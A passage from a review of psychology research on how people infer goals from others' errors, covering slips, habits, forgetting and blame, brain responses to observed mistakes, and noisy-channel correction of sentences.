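The study cannot show which error people thought they were watching. A player who heads for an impossible target may not have planned far enough ahead, or may have a false belief about the map. The participants had just tried to solve the same puzzles themselves, including nine impossible ones, and had taken about 15 steps on average before realising that a puzzle had no solution. That experience may have made them more likely than usual to expect the same error from someone else.

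On maps where one target was easy and the other hard, people raised their probability that the player was going for the easy target from 0.69 to 0.86 after seeing the player move following a short pause, but only to 0.75 following a long one. People therefore treat a pause as a sign of planning. Pauses might also help distinguish slips from planning mistakes, since a wrong move after long thought looks more like a planning mistake. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and adding pauses to their model didn't improve its overall match to people's judgments.

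### Brain responses to other people's errors

People may distinguish kinds of error without being able to say so, and brain measurements might reveal this. Several studies have compared responses to different errors, but their categories rarely correspond to slips, lapses and planning mistakes.

van Elk, Bousardt and colleagues (2012), in *Using Goal- and Grip-Related Information for Understanding the Correctness of Other's Actions*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at pictures of someone using everyday objects. Sometimes the person took hold of the wrong object first, such as the empty cup instead of the coffee pot. Sometimes the person took the right object in the wrong way, for example by holding the coffee pot near the top instead of by its handle. Nineteen people took part, and 14 had recordings clean enough to analyse.

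Wrong objects and wrong grips both produced a P3, a positive wave that often follows something unexpected, and then a slower positive wave. The response began about 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared for wrong objects and about 360 milliseconds after for wrong grips. Wrong objects had the larger effect between 300 and 520 milliseconds, and wrong grips had the larger effect between 740 and 1,000 milliseconds.

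The paper sometimes calls picking up the wrong object a "goal error", which could mislead a reader interested in goal inference. Somebody who picks up the cup before the coffee pot still wants coffee in the cup. The error could be a slip or a faulty plan about what to do first, and the pictures don't show which. A wrong grip is ambiguous in the same way.

Van Elk and colleagues favour a simpler explanation for the difference in timing. To spot a wrong object, viewers have to shift their attention to the other object, and this shift is large and obvious. To spot a wrong grip, they first have to see which object the hand is holding and then attend to another part of it. Participants knew that a question about either the object or the grip would follow every sequence, so they were looking out for both.

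Cardellicchio, Hilt and colleagues (2018), in *Early modulation of intra-cortical inhibition during the observation of action mistakes*, compared an agent's error with an event that was not the agent's fault. They showed 19 people sequences of pictures in which someone ties a knot. In the fifth picture, the rope either went through the loop the right way, went through it the wrong way, or suddenly appeared cut in two. The researchers call the cut rope a "control error", although the person tying the knot did nothing wrong.

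The researchers measured brain activity indirectly, by delivering magnetic pulses over the part of the brain that controls the hand and recording the resulting twitch in a finger muscle. When two pulses come 3 milliseconds apart, the first normally dampens the twitch that the second produces, so a larger twitch means less inhibition in the motor area. At 120 milliseconds after the picture appeared, this paired-pulse measure was 142% of its resting level for the wrongly passed rope, compared with 116% for the correct knot and 122% for the cut rope. At 240 milliseconds, it was highest for the cut rope, at 146%, and had fallen to 119% for the wrongly passed rope. Single pulses produced no such differences.

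In this experiment, the motor system responded at different times to an agent's error and to an outside obstacle, a distinction that would be very useful to an observer inferring goals. Cardellicchio and colleagues suggest that the early effect depends on comparing the movement with what the viewer expected, while the later one may require more abstract reasoning about whether the knot is still possible. But the two pictures also look different, and a rope falling apart by itself is stranger than one passed the wrong way, so these differences might also explain the timing. The experiment also does not separate slips from planning mistakes, because a person who has learned the knot wrongly will intend to pass the rope the wrong way.

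Some earlier imaging work bears more directly on whether an agent has erred or wants something unexpected. Cardellicchio and colleagues cite findings that unusual actions activate different parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain near the midline, depending on whether the agent acts intentionally. This suggests that the brain may register the difference between an accident and an odd choice, but the findings don't address different kinds of accident.

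In the newest of these studies, *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, Musco, Sacheli and colleagues (2025) scanned 24 people as they took turns with a partner to play two-note melodies. The partner was supposedly either another participant or a computer, but the same program controlled both and played the wrong note half the time. In some blocks the two players shared the goal of completing the melody, so a wrong note lost the participant a point. In others each player had a separate note to play, and the partner's errors made no difference.

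Wrong notes activated much the same network of brain regions in every condition, which Musco and colleagues interpret as a general response to a violated expectation. People also slowed down after a partner's error, by about 9% when they shared a goal and 4% when they did not. Whether they thought the partner was human made no detectable difference to this slowing. Musco and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which kind of partner had erred from the pattern of brain activity. It was right 70.8% of the time with a shared goal and 58.3% without one.

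Only the first of those figures was reliably better than chance, but the difference between them is small, at 34 correct out of 48 against 28 out of 48, with two patterns per person. Participants were also only moderately convinced by the cover story, with a median rating of 54.5 out of 100. More importantly for goal inference, every error was a wrong note, so the study provides evidence about how people respond to an error they care about, but not about whether they distinguish a slip from a bad plan.

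Errors are usually surprising, which is a common difficulty in this research. In *Slip or fallacy?*, Albrecht and Bellebaum (2023) studied small and large errors in piano playing (one and two keys off), and the title refers to how serious an error is. They cite evidence from their own laboratory that the brain's response to an observed action depends mainly on how expected the action was, and much less on whether it was correct. If so, two kinds of error could produce different signals only because one is more surprising, and equally surprising errors could produce the same signal even if people understand them differently.

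Timing is also a problem, because these experiments measured responses within about a second of a picture, or slower changes tied to a single note. A response to the first wrong step cannot depend on what the agent does afterwards, but the clues that separate a slip from a planning mistake often come much later, when the agent turns round after one step or walks all the way to the bus stop.

A small change could nevertheless make the melody task a fair test. In that task, the same picture of a key press can show a correct or a wrong note, depending on the instruction before it, so the picture alone does not reveal the error. Participants could see the partner play a wrong note and then learn either that the partner had meant to play the right one or that the partner had worked out the melody incorrectly. The note and the surprise it caused would be the same in both cases. If the two explanations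 were also equally unexpected, any difference in the later brain response would be much easier to attribute to what participants believed about the partner's plan.

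## Experiments on how people read habits and forgetting

Alanqary and colleagues' animations left out habits and lapses, which are common in everyday life. Other researchers have studied how observers judge them, mostly with short written stories. Participants usually knew what the person in the story wanted, so the results are more relevant to prediction and blame than to goal inference.

### A shortcut on the way home

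Norman classes an action as a slip when a familiar routine replaces the intended one. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested whether observers expect this. In Experiment 1a, 264 adults looked at a map and saw someone take the shortest route home from work, twice in one group and eight times in another. A shortcut then opened, and the participants predicted which way the person would go. Someone who plans the journey should take the shortcut, while someone acting from habit may keep to the old road.

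Most participants expected the person to take the shortcut, including 94% of those who had seen two trips and 86% of those who had seen eight. The difference was statistically reliable but small. The researchers then told everyone that the person had kept to the old route and asked why. Habit appeared in the explanations of 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group, so people often used habit to explain a choice that few had predicted. The 43% and 57% figures may be a little high because Gershman and colleagues counted any answer containing words such as "usual", "always" or "familiar", which would include an answer saying that the person liked the familiar road.

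Experiment 1b measured how the expectation grows with repetition. Gershman and colleagues told 51 people that a commuter called Bob might miss the shortcut if he had formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 days. The average predicted probability that he would keep to the old route was about 0.3 after five days, was still below 0.5 after 20 days, and levelled off at around 0.5.

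The instructions probably produced much of this curve. Participants read that Bob might miss the shortcut because of habit, and that the habit's strength might change with the number of trips. They then answered questions about larger and larger numbers. In Experiment 1c, Gershman and colleagues removed every mention of habit and asked 33 new people. The average rank correlation between the number of days and the predicted probability of the old route fell from 0.57 to 0.06, which was not reliably different from zero.

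### Habit or preference

Repetition can also suggest that a person likes something. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that people who had seen eight trips may simply have been surer that the traveller preferred that road. A little noise in people's choices is enough to make repetition evidence of a preference, even though the old route was the shortest one open and anybody in a hurry would have taken it.

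If someone who loves the road takes it on 99% of trips, and someone with no special liking for it takes it on 90%, each trip along the road multiplies the odds that the traveller loves it by 1.1. An observer who starts out 5% confident that the traveller loves the road will be 6% confident after two trips and 10% after eight. In Experiment 1a, the share of participants who did not predict the shortcut rose from 6% to 14%, so participants inferring a preference could explain much of that result.

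It fits Experiment 1c less well. By the same arithmetic, the observer would be over 99% sure after 100 trips that Bob liked the route, yet people's predictions hardly changed between 5 days and 100. This is evidence against both explanations, at least as ones people think of unprompted. The evidence is not strong, because the sample was small and the question asked how likely Bob was to "fail" to take the shortcut, which presents the old route as an error.

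Gershman and colleagues suspect that people expect too much rational planning from others. They suggest that people notice their own planning more than their own habits because planning demands conscious attention. They also cite a study in which most people, after nine trips through a virtual maze, overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. By comparison, only 14% of the observers expected the traveller to miss the shortcut after eight trips.

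But people inside a maze have to discover a shortcut, whereas the observers saw it on a map and may have assumed that the traveller knew about it. Someone who doesn't know that a road has opened is planning sensibly with outdated beliefs. Gershman and colleagues concede that they cannot tell from their data whether people attribute habits too rarely, because they did not measure how often real commuters keep to an old route.

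### The office door

The later experiments use a mistake that a preference is unlikely to explain. A man starts a new job and learns that his office door knob works if he turns it clockwise but jams if he turns it counter-clockwise. The knobs in his home turn clockwise in one version of the story and counter-clockwise in the other. Some participants predicted which way he would turn the office knob. Others read that he had turned it the wrong way, trapping a co-worker inside for the day, and rated how much they blamed him.

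Gershman and colleagues ran the basic version with 121 people. They then varied how quickly the man acted and how much he had on his mind, with 81 people in each experiment. Both scales in the table run from 0 to 100.

| What varied in the story | Prediction (100 = definitely the right way) | Blame for jamming the door |
|---|---|---|
| Knobs at home turn the right way, or the wrong way | 83, or 41 | 69, or 48 |
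| He has the wrong habit and acts at once, or hesitates first | 33, or 64 | No reliable difference |
| He is preoccupied, or focused | 54, or 67 | 39, or 49 |

When the man had the wrong habit, people thought he was slightly more likely to jam the door than to open it, despite the warning. They thought he was much more likely to open it if he hesitated, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that observers treat a pause as a sign of planning. Hesitation made no difference to their predictions when he had the right habit, and preoccupation affected their predictions most when he had the wrong one. People therefore seem to know that a habit can take over and when it is likely to.

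These effects are far larger than those on the map. Gershman and colleagues suggest that habits seem more plausible in short, routine acts than in finding one's way, and that their procedure may have drawn attention to habit. The procedure probably did contribute, because every participant read both versions of the story, and an obvious difference between them was which way the knobs turned at home. The participants' predictions also fit poorly with the idea that people expect too much planning. A predicted error rate of over 50% seems high for a man who has just been warned, although nobody measured the real rate.

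A further group of 41 people chose among three explanations for the wrong turn, one of which gave the man a different goal.

| Explanation | Knobs at home turn the wrong way | Knobs at home turn the right way |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to turning knobs this way | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his co-worker | 1 | 5 |

When there was no habit to explain the wrong turn, most people attributed it to another kind of error. Only four more people concluded that the man had meant to do harm, a difference too small to rule out chance. The list did not include forgetting the warning, which would be a lapse, and some people who chose habit may have had that in mind.

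Another forty people chose an explanation and then rated how much the man was to blame. Those who called the wrong turn an accident blamed him more than those who called it a habit, although under both explanations he wanted the door to open. Gershman and colleagues suggest that an accident seems easier to prevent than a habit, which pulls the person the wrong way.

### What people infer when someone forgets them

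Forgetting also raises the question of whether the forgetter cares. In *On Being Forgotten*, Ray, Gomillion and colleagues (2019) asked 56 students at a British university to keep a two-week diary, near the start of the academic year, of every time someone forgot something about them. The students recorded 461 incidents, about eight each. In nearly half, the other person forgot a personal detail, such as the student's name or subject. Only 40 involved a forgotten promise, so most were failures to recall a fact rather than lapses in carrying out an intention.

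The students generously attributed 359 of the incidents to circumstances, such as having met too many new people, or to the other person's generally poor memory. They attributed only 91 to the relationship, for example by supposing that the other person was not interested in them. Even so, they felt slightly less important to the forgetter than before. Their average rating was 3.73 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, about a third of a standard deviation below that midpoint.

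Incidents that the students blamed on the relationship had the largest effect, with an average of 3.33. When Ray and colleagues left those incidents out, the average was 3.84, still about a quarter of a standard deviation below the value for no change. An innocent explanation therefore reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The diary may exaggerate the effect, because the students were watching for people forgetting them.

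The laboratory study avoided this problem by never mentioning forgetting. Each of 44 participants answered increasingly personal questions with a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. The participant then read what the partner had supposedly written from memory about the conversation. If the partner had forgotten most of it, participants concluded that the conversation had mattered less to the partner and liked the partner less. If the partner had remembered it well, neither judgement changed reliably.

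The difference between the two groups was large for importance, accounting for 31% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 13% for liking. The lack of any change after good recall agrees with the earlier calculation, in which remembering was weaker evidence than forgetting. However, somebody who cannot recall a conversation minutes later may not have been listening, so this kind of forgetting is better evidence of indifference than forgetting an errand at the end of a busy week.

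Ray and colleagues also ran two studies with written stories. In one, 325 people read about someone who remembered or forgot a past interaction with a friend. When the story gave no reason for the forgetting, 84% of readers attributed it to circumstances or a poor memory. In another version, the forgetter routinely paid attention to other people but not to this friend, and even then only 32% blamed the relationship. Readers still thought the interaction mattered less to someone who had forgotten it than to someone who remembered it, even when the story gave an innocent reason.

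In the other study, 286 people read about someone who had either forgotten or remembered a friend's food preference. On average, they rated the preference's importance to that person at 2.96 if the person had forgotten it and 4.58 if the person had remembered. Forgetting also made the friendship seem less close, though by a smaller amount (4.43 against 4.95). These differences were about the same for casual and very close friends.

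Ray and colleagues suggest that people automatically infer a lack of interest and then make too little allowance for the circumstances. This bias is well known, but the evidence can be explained without it because, as in the earlier calculation, even a genuine lapse can be evidence of low concern. A busy friend will tend to forget the things that matter least to her, so "she was busy" and "it didn't matter much to her" can both be correct. To demonstrate a bias, researchers would have to measure how much forgetting depends on importance and then show that observers infer a greater lack of interest than this justifies.

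### Care, stress and blame

If observers blame people for forgetting because it shows a lack of concern, they should blame a person much less after learning that he cared. Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility for Forgetting*, tested this with stories about Randy, who promises to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake and then drives past the shop. The researchers varied how much Randy cared about the errand and how much stress he was under. They ran three experiments, with 281, 399 and 387 people.

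Stress affected blame more than care did. In the second experiment, stress accounted for 15% of the variation in blame that other factors left unexplained, and care for 3%. In the third, where Randy forgets to submit a travel form at work, the figures were 36% and less than 1%, and the effect of care on blame was not reliable. Care still had a small, reliable effect on every measure in the first two experiments, and in the third it affected how guilty readers thought Randy should feel. Murray and colleagues therefore go too far when they state in their abstract that care does not affect judgements of responsibility. Stress only partly excused Randy, since readers still held him somewhat responsible when he was under a lot of it.

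Readers understood how much Randy wanted the ingredients. In the second experiment, they rated his care at about 5.8 out of 7 when the story said he cared and about 2 when it said he didn't. Yet the amount they blamed him differed only slightly between the two versions.

The same ratings weakly suggest that an excuse can change how much people think someone cares. When the story said that Randy did not care, readers rated his care at 2.33 if he was under high stress and 1.71 if he was not. An observer who thinks stress makes anyone forgetful should reason this way, because a lapse under stress is weaker evidence of indifference. But the difference was small and did not appear in the third experiment.

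### Failure of control

Stress may excuse forgetting because it leaves people with less control over their attention. The 2019 stories could not establish this, because they also varied what Randy was thinking about. In one version of the third experiment's story, he was worrying about his father, who was in hospital with chest pain. In the other, he was wondering what to do with a spare football ticket. Readers may have excused his forgetting in the first version because his father deserved his attention.

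Murray, Krasich and colleagues, in *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, kept the subject of Randy's thoughts the same. In one version, his mind wandered idly and he could easily have brought it back to the errand, while in the other, his mind was racing and he could not. Average blame on a seven-point scale was 5.66 when he had more control and 4.45 when he had less, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations among 104 people. With the travel form, the averages were 6.01 and 5.20, a difference of 0.58 standard deviations among 118 people.

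In a separate study, 363 people judged how easy it would have been for Randy to remember some ice cream in a hot car, or a child in a shopping trolley. The easier they thought it would have been, the more they blamed him. This judgement accounted statistically for most of the relationship between perceived control and blame.

People may judge how much control another person has by thinking of their own. Murray, Krasich and colleagues asked some participants to recall three times when they had wanted to pay attention to something important but failed. These participants then rated Randy slightly lower on fault and blame than participants who had recalled trips to the grocery store (an average of 5.21 versus 5.69). The difference was no longer reliable when the researchers added ratings of guilt and moral responsibility to the score.

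Research on negligence also suggests that people object to the failure of thought itself. In the three studies in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?* (Sarin and Cushman), participants punished careless people whether or not harm followed. They punished careless people who caused no harm more than people who caused harm without being careless. In *One thought too few*, Sarin and Cushman (2024) argue that bad outcomes, bad character and earlier choices explain many cases of punishment for negligence but not all of them. On their view, punishment can train people to bring the right thing to mind next time, which would be a reason to punish even someone who plainly meant well.

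*Varieties of Negligence* (2026) distinguishes failures of thought partly by whether the person lacked diligence. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants in all. Participants ordinarily blamed people more for failing to do something if those people said they had forgotten. They tended to think that such failures could and should have been prevented. Forgetting reduced blame only when it seemed harder to prevent, because the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

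### When blame and goal inference differ

People therefore treat a lapse as noise, as evidence of low concern or as a failure of control depending on what researchers ask them. When asked how much something mattered to the person who forgot it, they take the forgetting as evidence that it mattered less. Their judgments of blame depend mostly on whether the person could have remembered. In neither case do they treat the lapse as pure noise, although they often describe it that way when they explain it.

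Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong's result shows how far the answers to the two questions can diverge. In the earlier calculation, learning that the man had forgotten the cup made his colleague more confident that he cared about his promise. The same news could also make the colleague blame him more for being careless, without doubting that he cared, if it suggests that he could easily have written himself a note.

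In the door experiments, the man's hesitation made people expect fewer wrong turns of the knob but did not affect how much they blamed him for making one. Gershman and colleagues point out that the people rating blame already knew he had turned the knob the wrong way, and may have concluded that habit caused the mistake despite his hesitation.

These studies do not establish how the same observer's judgements of care and blame are related. Ray and colleagues measured inferred importance but not blame. Murray and colleagues measured both care and blame in their 2019 study, but their stories stated how much Randy cared, so readers had little left to infer. It would be more informative to leave his concern unstated and have readers judge both, especially if some readers were told that he had forgotten and others only that he had come home without the ingredients.

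A person's reputation for forgetting should also affect the two judgements differently. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues describe a man who burns a friend's birthday cake because his mind is elsewhere. Some participants read that he was forgetful and others that he was conscientious. The 225 participants who were told nothing about his control over his thoughts that day blamed him about equally under either description. Participants thought the forgetful man had less control over his thoughts, which lowered blame, but they also seemed to count forgetfulness as a character flaw, which raised it. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and did so again among 233 people who read about a missed bus stop.

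An observer judging how much the man values the friendship has reason to treat the two descriptions differently. A forgetful man might burn a cake meant for anyone, so one burnt cake is weak evidence of how he feels about this friend. A conscientious man rarely forgets, and if he forgets mainly what he cares least about, the friend has more reason to doubt that he values the friendship.

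## Experiments on how readers correct errors in sentences

In the burnt-cake story, the researchers told participants about the man's reputation. Outside experiments, observers mostly have to learn from experience what kinds of error a person makes. Some of the best evidence that they can do this comes from studies of reading.

Language suits such experiments well. A reader has to infer the sentence a writer or speaker intended from words that may contain errors, so the intended sentence corresponds to the goal. Experimenters can remove a word, add one or swap two anywhere in a sentence. Readers can then write down what they think the speaker meant, and comparing their version with the printed one shows which error they inferred. They don't have to describe the error, which people who recognised a misspelled block tower often could not do.

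### The noisy-channel formula

Psychologists who model this inference borrow the idea of a noisy channel from communication engineering, where it means a link that sometimes garbles the messages sent through it. The formula is Bayes' rule again:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended).

The prior reflects how likely people are to say a given sentence, based on its meaning and grammar. The likelihood is the reader's noise model, which gives the probability that the intended sentence would turn into the perceived one. It covers every source of error, including misspeaking by the speaker or misreading by the reader.

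"The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. More probably, the intended sentence was "The mother gave the candle to the daughter" and the "to" was lost. With invented numbers, say people intend the sensible sentence 100 times as often as the literal one, a "to" goes missing with probability 0.01, and the literal sentence arrives intact with probability 0.99. The odds in favour of the sensible sentence are then 100 × 0.01 to 1 × 0.99, which gives it a probability of 0.50.

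"The mother gave the daughter to the candle" makes sense if the intended sentence was "The mother gave the daughter the candle" and "to" was added by mistake. Inserting a particular word should be a rarer error than deleting one, because any word in the vocabulary could be inserted, but only the few words in the sentence could be deleted. If the probability of inserting "to" is 0.005, the sensible reading has a probability of 0.34. "The ball kicked the girl" could come from "The ball was kicked by the girl" only if "was" and "by" were both left out. If deletions are independent, that has a probability of 0.01², and the probability of the sensible reading falls to 0.01.

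How often errors and strange sentences occur should also affect how readers interpret a sentence. If words went missing twice as often, the probability of the sensible candle sentence would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. If people said strange things often enough to cut the prior odds in its favor from 100 to 1 to 40 to 1, the probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.29.

### The number of edits and the rate of errors

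Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) tested all of these predictions in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*. Participants took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to MIT News. The researchers reversed the roles in ordinary sentences to make implausible ones, such as "The ball kicked the girl", and then asked a yes-or-no question. Anyone who answered "yes" to "Did the ball kick something/someone?" had taken that sentence literally. Each basic experiment mixed 10 implausible sentences with 70 plausible ones.

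The percentages below come from a later talk, Gibson (2016), *Language processing over a noisy channel*.

| What a sensible reading requires | Worked example | Readers who gave the sensible reading |
|---|---|---|
| One missing word | 0.50 | 54.0% |
| One extra word | 0.34 | 33.9% |
| Two edits | 0.01 | 6.6% |

The invented numbers could be tuned to fit almost any percentages, so only the ordering counts as a prediction.

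When the researchers put errors into 30 of the 60 filler sentences, sensible readings of the one-edit sentences rose from 43.9% to 57.3%. When they instead raised the share of implausible sentences from one in eight to five in sixteen, sensible readings fell to 27.4%. The test sentences were the same throughout, so readers must have used what they had learned from the other sentences. However, the planted errors were a mixture of missing, extra and swapped words, so readers could have learned only that the source was unreliable, not which kinds of error to expect.

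### Learning which errors a source makes

In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues (2018) separated the kind of error from the error rate. They told participants to expect transcriptions of someone's speech, which might contain errors. Participants retyped 95 sentences and edited any they thought the speaker had not intended.

Sixty of the sentences were error-free fillers and 15 were implausible test sentences. Five groups of readers saw different versions of the other 20. One group saw them with a word missing ("in the nick time"), one with an extra word ("to in the nick of time") and one with two words swapped ("in the time of nick"). A fourth group saw an equal mixture of the three errors, and the fifth saw the sentences without errors.

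Many of the test sentences allowed more than one correction. A reader could change "The bat swung the player" to "The bat was swung by the player", which restores two missing words, or to "The player swung the bat", which undoes a swap. The researchers used each edit to identify the error the reader had inferred, without knowing which group the reader belonged to.

The four groups that saw errors each saw 20, but they corrected the test sentences differently. This would not be expected if people learned only the error rate. The table gives results from the second experiment, a preregistered replication with 880 people. Each figure is the odds of a correction relative to the odds among readers who saw the mixture, so 1 would mean no difference.

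| Errors the readers saw | Odds of restoring missing words | Odds of undoing a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Missing words | 3.8 | 0.52 |
| Extra words | 3.6 | 0.47 |
| Swapped words | 0.52 (not reliable) | 2.3 |
| None | 1.2 (not reliable) | 0.96 (not reliable) |

If readers who saw the mixture of errors would correct a sentence by restoring words 25% of the time, readers who saw missing words would do so 56% of the time, because their odds were 3.8 times as high. The effect of swaps was also reliable in the first experiment, which had 293 participants. The effect of missing words in that experiment was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Readers who saw no planted errors had about twice the odds of leaving a test sentence unchanged.

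This is unusually direct evidence that people learn which type of error a source makes, because the error rate and test sentences stayed the same and each correction showed which error the reader had inferred. The block-tower experiments gave only indirect evidence of which errors people allowed for.

The results for extra words are weaker. Readers inferred an extra word in only 12% of their responses, compared with 27% for missing words and 54% for swaps. In the planned analysis, seeing extra words had no reliable effect on how often readers removed one. A supplementary analysis of all response types together did find an effect, but it also left the effect of swaps less certain. The wording of the test sentence influenced readers' corrections much more than exposure did. Most sentences had a preferred correction, and exposure only changed how often readers chose it.

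Surprisingly, seeing extra words made readers more likely to restore missing ones. Ryskin and colleagues speculate that readers who saw missing or extra words blamed a careless typist, who might both drop words and add stray ones. Readers who saw swaps may have blamed an inattentive speaker. If so, readers were inferring a cause and generalising from it to errors they had not seen. The result also counts against the simplest alternative, that readers repeated the edit they had practised, since these readers had practised removing words. But the increase was not reliable in the supplementary analysis, so practice could still explain part of the pattern.

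A larger limitation for goal inference is that the competing corrections usually mean the same thing. The player swings the bat whether two words went missing or two changed places. The experiment therefore shows that people learn a source's typical errors, but not that this changes what they think the speaker meant. A better test would use sentences such as "He left to the party early." A reader who expects stray words from this source should correct it to "He left the party early," and a reader who expects confused prepositions should correct it to "He left for the party early."

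### Answering questions and making corrections

Swaps were the most common error in Ryskin and colleagues' experiments, but readers in the 2013 experiments almost never seemed to infer them. If they had, they would often have understood "The ball kicked the girl" as a girl kicking a ball. Bader and Meng (2025) examined this conflict in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* by giving the same 36 people both tasks in German.

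German marks the subject and object of a sentence by the form of the article, so the object can come first. "Den Dackel hat der Knochen gegessen" means "the bone ate the dachshund", but swapping "den" and "der" changes the meaning to "the dachshund ate the bone". When Bader and Meng asked about implausible object-first sentences like this one, participants gave the literal answer only 53.9% of the time. Participants took implausible sentences in the usual subject-first order literally most of the time. When then asked to correct these subject-first sentences, they swapped the two nouns in 78% of cases.

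The same people therefore used noun swaps freely when correcting sentences and rarely when answering questions about them. Bader and Meng argue that the two tasks share a noise model but differ in the prior. A participant answering questions may suppose that the researchers printed a strange sentence on purpose, while a participant asked to correct it knows that it is wrong and only has to decide how it is wrong.

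This means that the preference for swaps among Ryskin and colleagues' readers may not carry over to ordinary reading. It doesn't undermine the comparison between their groups, who all did the same task. Observers of behaviour could be affected in a similar way. Asking them "What went wrong here?" implies that something did, which rules out the possibility that the agent wanted that outcome.

### Speakers' repairs and readers' repairs

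In most of these studies, the researchers made up the errors. In *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) used natural errors from Switchboard, a collection of recorded conversations. They found 576 utterances in which a speaker said one word and immediately replaced it with another, and added 480 without such a repair. They removed the repairs and showed readers the original wording with the conversation before it. The 66 readers could replace a word that looked wrong but could not add or delete words.

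Readers changed something in 45% of responses to utterances that the speaker had repaired, and in 22% of responses to those the speaker had not repaired. They agreed with each other only modestly. In some responses to repaired utterances, the reader changed a different word from the one the speaker had corrected. For example, one speaker mentioned a fish store on the "east coast" and corrected this to "northeast coast", but a reader kept "east coast" and changed the fish store to a tourist store.

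Readers and speakers tended to repair different errors. Readers were more likely to make a correction when the spoken word sounded like the intended one and when the intended word fitted the context much better. Speakers were more likely to repair an error when the two words sounded less alike and when a reader would have had more trouble recovering the meaning. Upadhye and colleagues suggest that the two strategies complement each other, with speakers repairing the errors that listeners could not correct alone. This part of the analysis is exploratory. Nobody knows what the speakers intended when they made no repair, so the researchers used the readers' corrections as a guide to which errors speakers had left unrepaired.

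Readers missed some errors, such as when a speaker said that people were "standing around" and then changed it to "sitting around". "Standing around" makes sense, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error. The same should be true of actions. If a slip looks like a sensible step towards another goal, a Bayesian observer with no further evidence will infer that goal.

Some of the repairs may not correct errors. A speaker who replaces "east" with "northeast" could have said the wrong word or decided to be more precise. The same ambiguity arises with the man who turned round at the sign in the corridor.

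### Habits of expression and reliability

A person who regularly speaks in an unusual way can still be reliable. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, separate habits of speech from reliability by giving the listener three beliefs about a conversational partner. Identity includes the partner's habits of expression, such as calling the front cover of a car's engine a "bonnet" or a "hood". Fidelity is how reliably the partner's words match the intended message, given those habits. Knowledge is how much the partner knows about the world, which affects what the partner is likely to mean.

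In the version that Wu and Cai use for their illustrations, the likelihood of an utterance *u* given a message *m* is

P(u | m) = Φ × N(u; c(m), σ²) + (1 − Φ) × Uniform(u).

Here c(m) is the partner's usual way of expressing *m*, and N is a bell curve of width σ centred on it. With probability Φ, the fidelity, the utterance is close to the usual form, and otherwise it could be anything. In one example, an utterance favours one message over another by about 70 to 1 when Φ is 0.92, but by only 4 to 1 when Φ is 0.18, so a listener who assumes a lower Φ has to rely more on the prior.

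The evidence from accents fits this. Gibson's talk and Wu and Cai both describe an experiment in which people more often gave sentences like the candle one a sensible reading when they heard them in a foreign accent. The difference was about 20%, but sentences that needed two edits showed no reliable difference. The same speakers recorded the sentences with and without the accent.

Listeners also seem to expect particular errors from particular groups. Wu and Cai cite a study by Caffarra and Martin, who measured the P600, a brain wave that often accompanies the repair of a sentence, in Spanish listeners. Native English speakers who speak Spanish often get the gender of a noun wrong but less often confuse singular and plural. Their gender errors produced no P600 in the listeners, although the same errors from native Spanish speakers did. Singular and plural errors produced a P600 whichever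 group made them, but it came later when the speaker was a native English speaker.

Distinguishing habit from reliability would also help with goal inference, because a single noise term cannot represent both a person who predictably takes the old road home and one who often takes wrong turnings unpredictably. The knowledge term also allows for the possibility that the speaker has a false belief and means exactly what the odd sentence says. But the fidelity term, Φ, does not distinguish kinds of error. When an utterance departs from the usual form, the formula above treats all alternatives as equally likely. Φ alone therefore cannot describe a partner who drops words but never swaps them, which is the kind of error pattern that Ryskin and colleagues' readers appear to have learned.

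### "Good-enough" processing

According to a rival account, which psychologists call good-enough processing, people misread sentences because they use shortcuts that save effort and usually work, not because they reason about errors. A reader who sees "mother", "gave", "candle" and "daughter" may assume, without checking the grammar, that the mother gave the daughter the candle. This looks like a correction, but the reader never considered that the speaker might have made an error.

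Some evidence for this view comes from passive sentences. People often misidentify who did what in "The dog was bitten by the man". The noisy-channel account can explain this error as a correction of an implausible sentence. But when people are asked to name who did the action, they also make errors with plausible passives, which contain nothing to correct. Bader and Meng note that people do not make these errors when asked yes-or-no questions. They suspect that the naming task strains people's memory for a sentence they understood correctly.

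Other evidence comes from sentences that seem fine until one thinks about them, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have." In a 2024 study by Dario Paape, most participants said they understood sentences like this, but only some of those participants also marked the sentences as incorrect. Paape assumed that people must notice an error to correct it, and took the mixed result as a sign that rational correction and shortcuts both contribute to the illusion that these sentences make sense.

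Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, reject that assumption. They argue that the noisy-channel theory describes which reading people should reach but does not specify how they reach it or whether they know they have corrected anything, so both accounts could be true. Their model estimated how probable each sensible reading was, and it predicted how acceptable 494 people found different versions of the sentence. For example, it explained why "than I have" creates a stronger illusion than "than the teacher has". These results are good evidence that readings depend on both the prior and the noise, but a well-designed shortcut might give similar results.

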